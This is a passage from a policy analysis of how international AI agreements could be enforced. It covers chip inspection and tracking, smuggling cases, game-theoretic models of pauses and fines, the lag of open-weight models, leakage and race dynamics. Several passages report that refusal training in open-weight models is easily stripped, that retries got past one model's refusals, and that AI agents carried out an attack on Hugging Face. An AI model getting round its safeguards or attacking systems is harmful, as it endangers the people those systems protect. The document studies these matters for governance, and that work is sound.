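Koopmanschap and Barten, at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. They start from the principle that inspectors must control every site with enough chips to break the agreement. Inspectors would have to ensure that known chips are used within the rules, track each new chip to a monitored site, and find any hidden chips.

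In a monitored data centre, inspectors could compare what a developer says it trained with what its chips did. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and an inspector would repeat some of the steps between two copies and check whether the results match. If the developer had falsified 5% of the steps, an inspector who repeated 50 of them at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false step. Cameras and power measurements could reveal undeclared work. Some of these tools are unfinished, but inspectors who remained unsure could cut the power to the whole building. For that reason, Koopmanschap and Barten think this task is technically solvable.

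Inspectors would register each new chip at the factory and check it again after testing, packaging and installation. Members would refuse to send chips to unmonitored sites and stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. The two researchers expect this to work today, because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of detecting cheating. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the buildings that hold only 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more searching could still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, whereas Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, aims for each government to be able to inspect at least 98.5% of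 the other's chips.

How easily an outsider could spot a hidden site depends on its size. The signs in this table come from Koopmanschap and Barten, and the times assume the same 40% speed as above.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Signs visible from outside | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 3 days | 9.5 months |
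| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a small building | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 790 years |

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Electricity records are less useful, because a steady load of 10 MW might also come from a cryptocurrency mine or a smelter. A government that disguised its site would be harder to catch, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single analysis of open sources and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

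These results are fairly encouraging for a limit near today's frontier, because a site that satellites might miss would need years to train a frontier model. They are discouraging for a much lower limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, about 600 times smaller than the sites that satellites reliably find.

### What smugglers have got past

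The smuggling of chips past American export controls since 2022 is the best practical evidence of how well governments can track them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's compute. Indictments and news investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest of the estimate depends on assumptions about how much smuggling went undetected.

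SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. At one kilowatt per chip, that would be about 1.5 million chips, near the top of Epoch AI's range, though the two estimates may not cover the same period. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. But court cases include only the smugglers prosecutors have caught, and Nvidia would lose sales if the rules became stricter, so its figure is better read as a minimum.

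Some smugglers allegedly beat inspections with simple tricks. American prosecutors say that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Prosecutors accuse the defendants, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, of using a hair dryer to peel the labels off real servers and sticking them onto dummies for inspectors to find. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* adds that the buyer, a Bangkok company, did not have the 100 megawatts of data centre capacity that so many servers would need. American officials say Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a "red flag".

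Counting chips in a customer's warehouse can also give an uncertain answer. According to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Nvidia audited a Singapore company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the at least 136,000 Nvidia chips that the company, Megaspeed, had imported. Nvidia later said it had accounted for "substantially" all of them by visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

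Customs officers catch some shipments. In October, officers in Malaysia found 30 servers worth over $12 million declared as ordinary electronics, and they have linked the network behind the shipment to seizures worth more than $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. Both sums are much smaller than the $510 million in the American case.

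Trade records can reveal larger flows of chips afterwards. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Model weights can also provide evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs in the published weights of models from DeepSeek and Moonshot that the companies had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American rules ban from China. But Fernholz points out that the companies might have used chips in another country (*Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*). This evidence could support a penalty, but it becomes available only after the training run is over.

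An agreement that China had joined would be easier to enforce than export controls that China opposes, because Chinese officials would help. Smuggling would still make it harder to check how many chips each government declared. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the Chinese total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but with confidence only to within a factor of ten. If a third of those chips were smuggled, American inspectors could not use sales records to check China's declaration.

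### Where a chip is and who is using it

The US Congress may soon require exporters to check where their chips end up. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be inspections, statements from companies or location signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

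Location signals rely on a computer at a known place, which sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals cross about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the chip's secret key.

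The technical objection to the bill's tracking requirements has weakened since March, when the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account. On 30 November it announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits.

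Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections instead of location signals and gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case support this, since a smuggler who knows the inspection date has time to prepare.

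The bill was not yet law on 4 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two others to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chip-making machines. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump will have to sign this one because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

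A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which has generally been legal. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's compute. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts some of this access. Certain chip shipments now need a licence if the overseas data centre supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. A data centre that starts serving such customers with chips it already owns may also need a licence. Officials can enforce the rule only if they know who the data centre's customers are.

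### What a chip count misses

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires. If they cut it a hundredfold, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^25, and 10,000 hidden chips could train it in a month instead of eight years. Regulators would have to keep lowering their compute threshold, and each time they did, they would have more sites to monitor and forbidden sites would be easier to hide.

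A developer might also spread a training run over several sites. If the slow connections between them reduced training speed only slightly, ten sites of 1,000 chips could do the work of one site of 10,000, and none would need the cooling equipment that makes the larger site detectable. Consumer graphics cards also make detection harder, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis.

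Running a finished model uses the same kinds of chips as training a new one. ChinaTalk estimates that China needs at least 431,000 H100-equivalents to run models and about 128,000 to train them. A ban on large training runs would therefore leave most chips in lawful use, and a cheater could switch some of them to training. Running a model can also be dangerous without a large training run, since a company could set thousands of copies of an existing model to work on cyberattacks or on designing its successor.

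Chip counts are least useful for rules about how developers behave. Inspectors could not enforce Amodei's proposed waiting period by counting chips, because compliance depends on which model the company's researchers are using. An embedded evaluator or a whistleblower would be much more likely to notice a violation.

### Why a pause becomes harder to hold

If inspectors discover a violation, the other side still has to learn of it early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much time that side would have if two countries, one six months behind the other, agreed to pause capability research for 36 months. In this scenario, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and their compute doubles every six months.

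If the follower secretly restarted on the first day of a pause, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months, just as if the leader had stopped alone. If both sides honored the pause for two years before the follower secretly restarted, its extra compute would cut the catch-up time to 5.7 months. The capability gap would look the same in both cases, but the leader would have less than half as long to react in the second.

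In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. If one country advances secretly and its rival does not find out in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival does find out in time, it restarts and both get 1. If the chance that the rival finds out in time is *q*, the cheater's average payoff is *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is less than the 2.5 from keeping the pause when *q* is greater than about 32%.

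Inspectors have some chance of discovering cheating each month, so with fewer months they must search harder to have a 32% chance overall. Searching harder costs more, and neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from pausing together instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance needs | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
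| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain disappears at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but each government would rather race than pay for it. Gan repeats the calculation, changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
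| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Cooperation never starts |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so each country has more to lose by cheating. In Gan's calculation, it lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. With monitoring at half the cost, the calculation ends at month 31.8 only because, from then on, the scheduled restart would come before a secret advance could succeed.

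Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more credible than the dates. A 32% chance of detection is also low, since a secret advance would still succeed about two times in three. Reducing that chance of success to 10%, even at the start of the pause, would require spending about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what either country would spend. A government that feared losing its security permanently would probably want that much assurance.

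The result also depends on what counts as winning. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival passes the level at which that country froze. If winning instead meant being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, the follower's cheating would fail in the same example, because the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still gets there first.

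A more dangerous race can make an agreement harder to enforce. Gan's scenario for the race itself puts the chance of catastrophe at 80%, much higher than the governments assume in the main example. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

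Growing compute shortens the time to react to cheating, and a cap on new chips would slow this. Under Plan A's rule for a breakdown of the agreement, a cheater could use its new chips until someone caught it but could not keep them for the race that followed.

### Fines and the decision to join

The other side can also penalize cheating. A large fine makes cheating less attractive, but it can discourage honest parties from joining, because a mistaken inspection could get them fined.

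In the two-developer example, suppose that B will pay the alignment tax as long as A belongs to the agreement. A then gets 8 by joining and paying, 10 by joining and cheating, and 5 by staying out. Suppose inspectors catch a cheater half the time and wrongly punish an honest member 5% of the time. With a fine of *F*, A can expect 8 − 0.05*F* if it is honest and 10 − 0.5*F* if it cheats. It will be honest if the fine is above about 4.4, and it will join if the fine is below 60. The range of fines that meets both conditions shrinks as inspections get worse.

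| Chance that a cheater is fined | Chance that an honest member is fined | Smallest fine that deters cheating | Largest fine at which A joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4.4 | 60 |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| 15% | 10% | 40 | 30 |

No fine works in the last row. A fine of 35 is too small to deter cheating but already large enough to keep A out. A larger fine would deter cheating but give A more reason to stay out. Better inspections would solve both problems.

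An audit can wrongly suggest cheating. If Nvidia's later count was right, a regulator that had fined Megaspeed after the first audit would have punished it for chips that were in other warehouses. An agreement could require a second inspection before any penalty, but that would delay the response. In Gan's example, a two-month delay ends cooperation eight months earlier.

National laws can impose heavier penalties than treaties and industry agreements, whose members must either keep penalties acceptable or make staying out less attractive. Suppose members refused to sell chips to outsiders, and this reduced A's payoff outside the agreement from 5 to 2. In the last row, A would then join at any fine below 60, and a fine between 40 and 60 would both let it join and deter it from cheating.

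## Do open-weight models and non-participating states escape the cost?

Inspections and fines work only on developers covered by a rule. Once a company publishes a model's weights, other people can run and modify the model without bearing the required costs. A foreign government or company may also never accept the rule. These two problems need different remedies, because even a treaty covering every foreign laboratory would not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

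### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

A developer pays for some safety measures once, such as testing a model before release, and for others whenever someone uses the model, such as monitoring for misuse. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can skip the monitoring.

How much this matters depends on how capable open-weight models are compared with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average lag at three months.

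Government institutes have paid most attention to cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack on its own, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these networks. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

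The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also measures general capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag for another Chinese model. The table adds two later estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

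| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | Average of the best models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the best models | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Best model tested | About 7 months |
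| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates come from different tests, so the two cyber figures aren't evidence that the gap widened between July and October. A single model's lag also varies by skill. In July the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable than the newest closed models at cyber tasks. A rule meant to prevent cyberattacks should therefore rely on cyber tests, and AISI warns against applying its figures to other skills.

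All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release. If careful developers kept their best models internal, as Anthropic and OpenAI did this autumn, open-weight models would seem to catch up even if they were no closer to those internal models. The lag also may not stay steady. AISI notes that the recent open-weight models it tested matched closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had seen.

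Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro on tasks that both always solved, and calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Opus and $0.28 for DeepSeek at the developers' advertised prices. A customer who can accept a model a few months old already has a reason to switch, and any safety cost that raises the price of closed models strengthens that reason.

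### How long their safeguards last

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a weakness for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. None of this is possible after the weights are public. The remaining protection is mostly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and AISI says that people with the weights can often easily reverse it. In AISI's own tests, safeguards hardly hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

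CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models' safeguards did, but that the model seemed harder to hijack or trick than other Chinese open-weight models. A model that starts with better safeguards is still safer for the many users who never try to remove them.

Flaws in open-weight models also persist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of these models cannot make anyone install a corrected version, and that companies building on a model inherit its weaknesses. Websites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users but not someone who already has a copy.

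Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and co-authors filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of several small models. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models with safeguards added later. They could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt. Users cannot simply switch filtering off, as they can monitoring, so it is one of the few safety measures that still work after a model's weights are released, though developers must still choose to bear its cost.

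Publishing weights has benefits despite these problems. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient data to another company, and the developer can't change or withdraw it later. Some safety research needs access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July.

### What the law requires of open-weight models

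The best-known exemption for open models is in the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models need only do the last two. Open-source developers based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

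The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, even if the weights are public. The exemption also requires a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a licence that forbids commercial use does not qualify, and neither does a model that the developer charges for.

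The guidelines leave a gap for people who modify models. As a rule of thumb, someone who changes a model becomes its legal developer only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Removing refusal training takes far less, so the person who does it does not take on the original developer's duty to make the model safe, though they may break other laws by misusing it.

Strong open-weight models may also fall below the compute threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the EU's threshold. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. If these figures are right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about a tenth of the compute. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has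 to identify the risk first. Moonshot and Z.ai may have trained their newer models with more compute.

Financial tests can miss the same companies. California's frontier AI law has no exemption for open-weight models, but its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to CAISI, Z.ai had $105 million in revenue in 2025, although investors valued it at $65 billion by July 2026. Even if its revenue doubles this year, as it has every year since 2022, it will still be less than half the limit. Anthropic's June framework would also cover a company that spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which is a better test than revenue for a company that gives its main product away.

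### Leakage by relocation and by copying

A rule can also push AI development towards countries that don't have it. Economists have studied this kind of leakage most closely for carbon. The leakage rate is the rise in emissions outside the countries with a climate policy, divided by the cut inside them. If European factories emit 100 tonnes less and foreign factories emit 14 tonnes more as a result, the rate is 14%. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion compared 25 modelling studies in 2014 and found an average forecast of 14%, with most forecasts between 5 and 25%.

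Studies disagree about whether past climate rules shifted emissions to countries without them. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, cut their own emissions by about 7% but did not reduce their carbon footprints, which also count the emissions from making the goods they import. They later found that these countries imported about 8% more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without targets. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no evidence that the EU's carbon market caused such a shift in European manufacturing. However, the EU gave exposed industries many of their permits free, so this is weak evidence about what a heavy cost would do.

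Leakage could be worse for AI than for steel or cement because customers can switch to a foreign model in an afternoon, and developers can rent computers abroad without building anything there. But a company can't avoid a rule on sales by moving. The AI Act covers any model that a developer puts on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Relocation is therefore mainly a way around rules on training and internal use, such as Amodei's waiting period.

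The same leakage rate can also do more damage in AI. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance a year of causing an accident, and a rule cuts this to 0.5%. The total risk falls from about 10% to 2.5%. If one developer moves abroad and ignores the rule, the total is 4%, so most of the benefit remains, as it does in most forecasts for carbon. But if the danger is that a model will help someone design a weapon, that person needs only one such model, so the four developers that comply achieve very little.

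Copying between AI developers has no close equivalent in the steel industry. A developer that is behind can learn from published research, hire people who know a rival's methods, steal weights, or train its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation). Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have built GLM-5.2 by illegally distilling GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If distillation is common, developers that bear the alignment tax also help rivals that don't, because the rivals get part of the capability without paying for the research or the safeguards.

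### When the leader slows and a foreign rival does not

A rival also gains less from copying as it nears a paused leader, because it has less left to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that the follower closes a fixed share of the remaining gap by copying each month and adds some progress from its own research.

For example, suppose the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower absorbs 10% of it and adds 2.5 units through its own research. If the leader stops, the follower initially gains 12.5 units a month, but this slows to about 7.5 when the gap is 50 and 3.5 when it is 10. Catching up therefore takes about 16 months, compared with 8 at the initial speed. The catch-up time is *T* = ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ, where *G* is the gap, δ the share absorbed each month and *a* the follower's own monthly progress.

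A leader that only slows down also has to decide when to do so. Gan compares several rules for the leading country, assuming the follower races at full speed and learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at that speed. The probabilities cover the same period of AI development as in Gan's model of three labs.

| Rule in the leading country | Catastrophe anywhere | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Catastrophe anywhere if the danger lasts until both finish |
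|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both race) | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Delay before using each new model for research | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |
| 25% of compute for safety, taken from customers | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
| 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| 12-month pause at the start, with safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |

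Ignoring the follower, the limit on monthly risk lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and the delay lowers it to 68%. When the follower is racing, both rules raise the worldwide chance of catastrophe, because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. Under the monthly limit, the follower gets within six weeks of catching up. Fixed shares of compute avoid much of this effect by spreading the delay over the whole period.

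This raises doubts about two proposals described earlier, the monthly risk limit that the AI Futures Project considers the ideal rule and Amodei's waiting period, which resembles the delay. Gan's result does not show that either is a mistake in practice, because the follower in the model never responds to the leader and the probabilities are assumptions taken from a scenario. But a government that chose between rules by their effect on its own companies could choose the wrong one.

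Slowing too much also has a downside. Gan finds that the best common rule for three domestic labs gives 0.06% of compute to capability research, but a foreign follower would then overtake them after about 14 months. To stay ahead, the labs would need to devote at least about 0.85%. If safety keeps its usual 5% of compute, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5%, and the worldwide chance of catastrophe is then 57%.

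The last column drops the other figures' assumption that the danger ends in both countries when one of them finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's. Even a successful 12-month pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99% to 94%. Making the follower safer helps most in that case. The chance of catastrophe after the pause would be 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, and 47% if it kept its own pace but also adopted half of what the leader learned.

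### If every lab published its findings

Gan also finds a case in which openness, which has so far looked like a way to escape the alignment tax, would end the race. In his model of three racing labs, described earlier, each lab speeds up because it might win the prize and because it bears only a third of the danger it adds. If every lab published every capability finding immediately, all three would work from the same frontier, so no lab could get ahead, and extra research by one would bring all of them to the finish earlier.

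If a lab did enough extra research to save itself a month working alone, it would save everyone a third of a month. The lab would get a third of the benefit of finishing a month sooner and bear a third of the added danger. It would therefore weigh the two as a common rule does and stop speeding up at the same point. The average share of compute spent on capability research falls from 50% to 0.06%, the same as under the common rule.

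Real releases miss the conditions for this in several ways:

- **Delay.** A lab that publishes late keeps a head start until it does. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, but had it to itself throughout development.
- **Private research.** A lab that keeps some findings back can again gain by racing. *Beyond the Binary* notes that many supposedly open releases include only the weights, without the training data and other components.
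- **Foreign rivals.** Published findings reach countries outside the rule. Gan's model of domestic labs leaves this out, and in his model of two countries faster copying gives a leader less time to pause.

Gan's result also covers only the danger that a lab loses control of its AI, not the danger that people misuse what labs publish. A government could limit misuse by having labs share findings only with one another, but it would then also have to keep those findings from foreign rivals. Under Plan A, the two governments would instead make their research transparent to each other. This would bring the main foreign rival into the arrangement, but both governments would give up secrecy they now value.

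### Proposed remedies

A law might let companies publish the weights of any model below a certain level of dangerous capability, but require evidence that a model above that level would be safe even after someone removed its safeguards. Most developers of open-weight models would then bear no extra cost. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) looks for a path of this kind between full openness and none. But the leading open-weight developers are now mostly Chinese, so an American release rule would not cover them. Even if China adopted one too, a single company elsewhere could publish a model that everyone could use.

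Governments can prepare for open-weight releases they cannot prevent. If open-weight models match today's best closed models in four to seven months, people who defend computer systems have that long to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses. A developer can lengthen this period by giving defenders access before the public, which would also delay attempts to distill the model from its answers.

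A few months are not always enough to prepare defences. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. Finding weaknesses faster is of limited use unless companies also deliver the fixes faster. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines and better ventilation, would take much longer to put in place than a software update.

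Supporters of an agreement propose making access to markets or chips depend on joining. In Branger and Quirion's review of carbon policy studies, charging imports for their carbon lowered the average forecast of leakage from 14% to 6%, and the EU began applying such a charge in January 2026. Governments could similarly require every AI service sold in their countries to meet the same safety standard. This would stop a foreign developer from taking the domestic market by skipping the alignment tax, but would have little effect on free downloads, military projects or sales elsewhere.

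Chips give members more influence, but offering access to them also makes cheating easier. American export controls apply whatever China does about safety, so they may slow Chinese developers but give China no reason to join an agreement. To work as an inducement, the controls would have to end for a country that accepted the rules and inspections, and that country would then have more compute for cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, but one with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Deterring the second follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

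The leader could instead protect its secrets. In the same model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly what chip controls aim to do, lengthens the catch-up time by 1.3 months, while halving the rate of copying lengthens it by 2.9 months. Gan does not model what either would cost, and no one knows how to halve copying while companies sell access to their models. But better security does not require a rival's consent, and developers already have a commercial reason to pay for it.

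## Would fewer developers make agreement easier, and would it be lawful?

Better security and tighter chip controls keep followers away from the frontier, and having fewer developers there may itself help. Two companies only have to watch each other, but six form 15 pairs, and any of the six can wreck an agreement by leaving. In a smaller group, each company also bears more of the danger it creates, so it has more reason to be careful.

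The number of developers can fall because companies merge, newcomers cannot afford to enter, licences are hard to get, or a government runs a single project of its own. Each of these has drawbacks. American antitrust law restricts mergers, and it may also forbid developers to agree on a slowdown, however few of them there are.

### Why more firms spend more on speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

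A much simpler calculation than theirs shows the mechanism. Suppose a firm's chance of being first is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance that its AGI is catastrophic equals the share of its resources it spent on speed. If nothing goes wrong, the winner gets 100. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 100, whoever caused it. The table shows the outcome when each firm divides its resources in the way that is best for itself.

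| Firms | Share spent on speed (also the chance of catastrophe) | Each firm's expected result | Result for a firm that drops out while the others carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20 | −20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −25 |
| 4 | 27% | −9 | −27 |
| 5 | 29% | −14 | −29 |

With four firms, each expects to lose by racing and would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out would expect to lose even more, because it would give up the prize and still suffer if a rival's system failed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar turning point in their model, which they call the critical market size. Firms expect to gain from AGI below that size, but above it they race even though they expect to lose, much like the two governments in the "suicide region" described earlier.

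The critical size depends on the stakes. In the simple example it is three firms, but it would be four if a catastrophe cost each firm only 50. Nobody has measured these stakes for real companies, so the theory cannot show whether today's handful of American laboratories is already too many.

The model also suggests that a cap on compute could make AGI less safe in a small industry. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of catastrophe in an industry below the critical size and raises it in one above that size. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda says that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities.

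### Two, three or four labs

Gan finds a similar effect in his model of racing labs, although in it each new lab adds its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed total. With three labs, each requires a safety gain of 8.3% before it accepts a month's delay. That figure rises as labs are added, because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from and ignores more of the danger it creates.

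| Labs | Required gain from a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe | Required gain if each lab adds a fixed danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0% |

Four labs race as hard as the model allows, leaving 5% of compute for safety. These results assume that the total danger at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs, so each of four labs contributes a quarter of it. That assumption is doubtful if the danger is that a lab loses control of its own model, because a fourth lab would then add another chance of failure.

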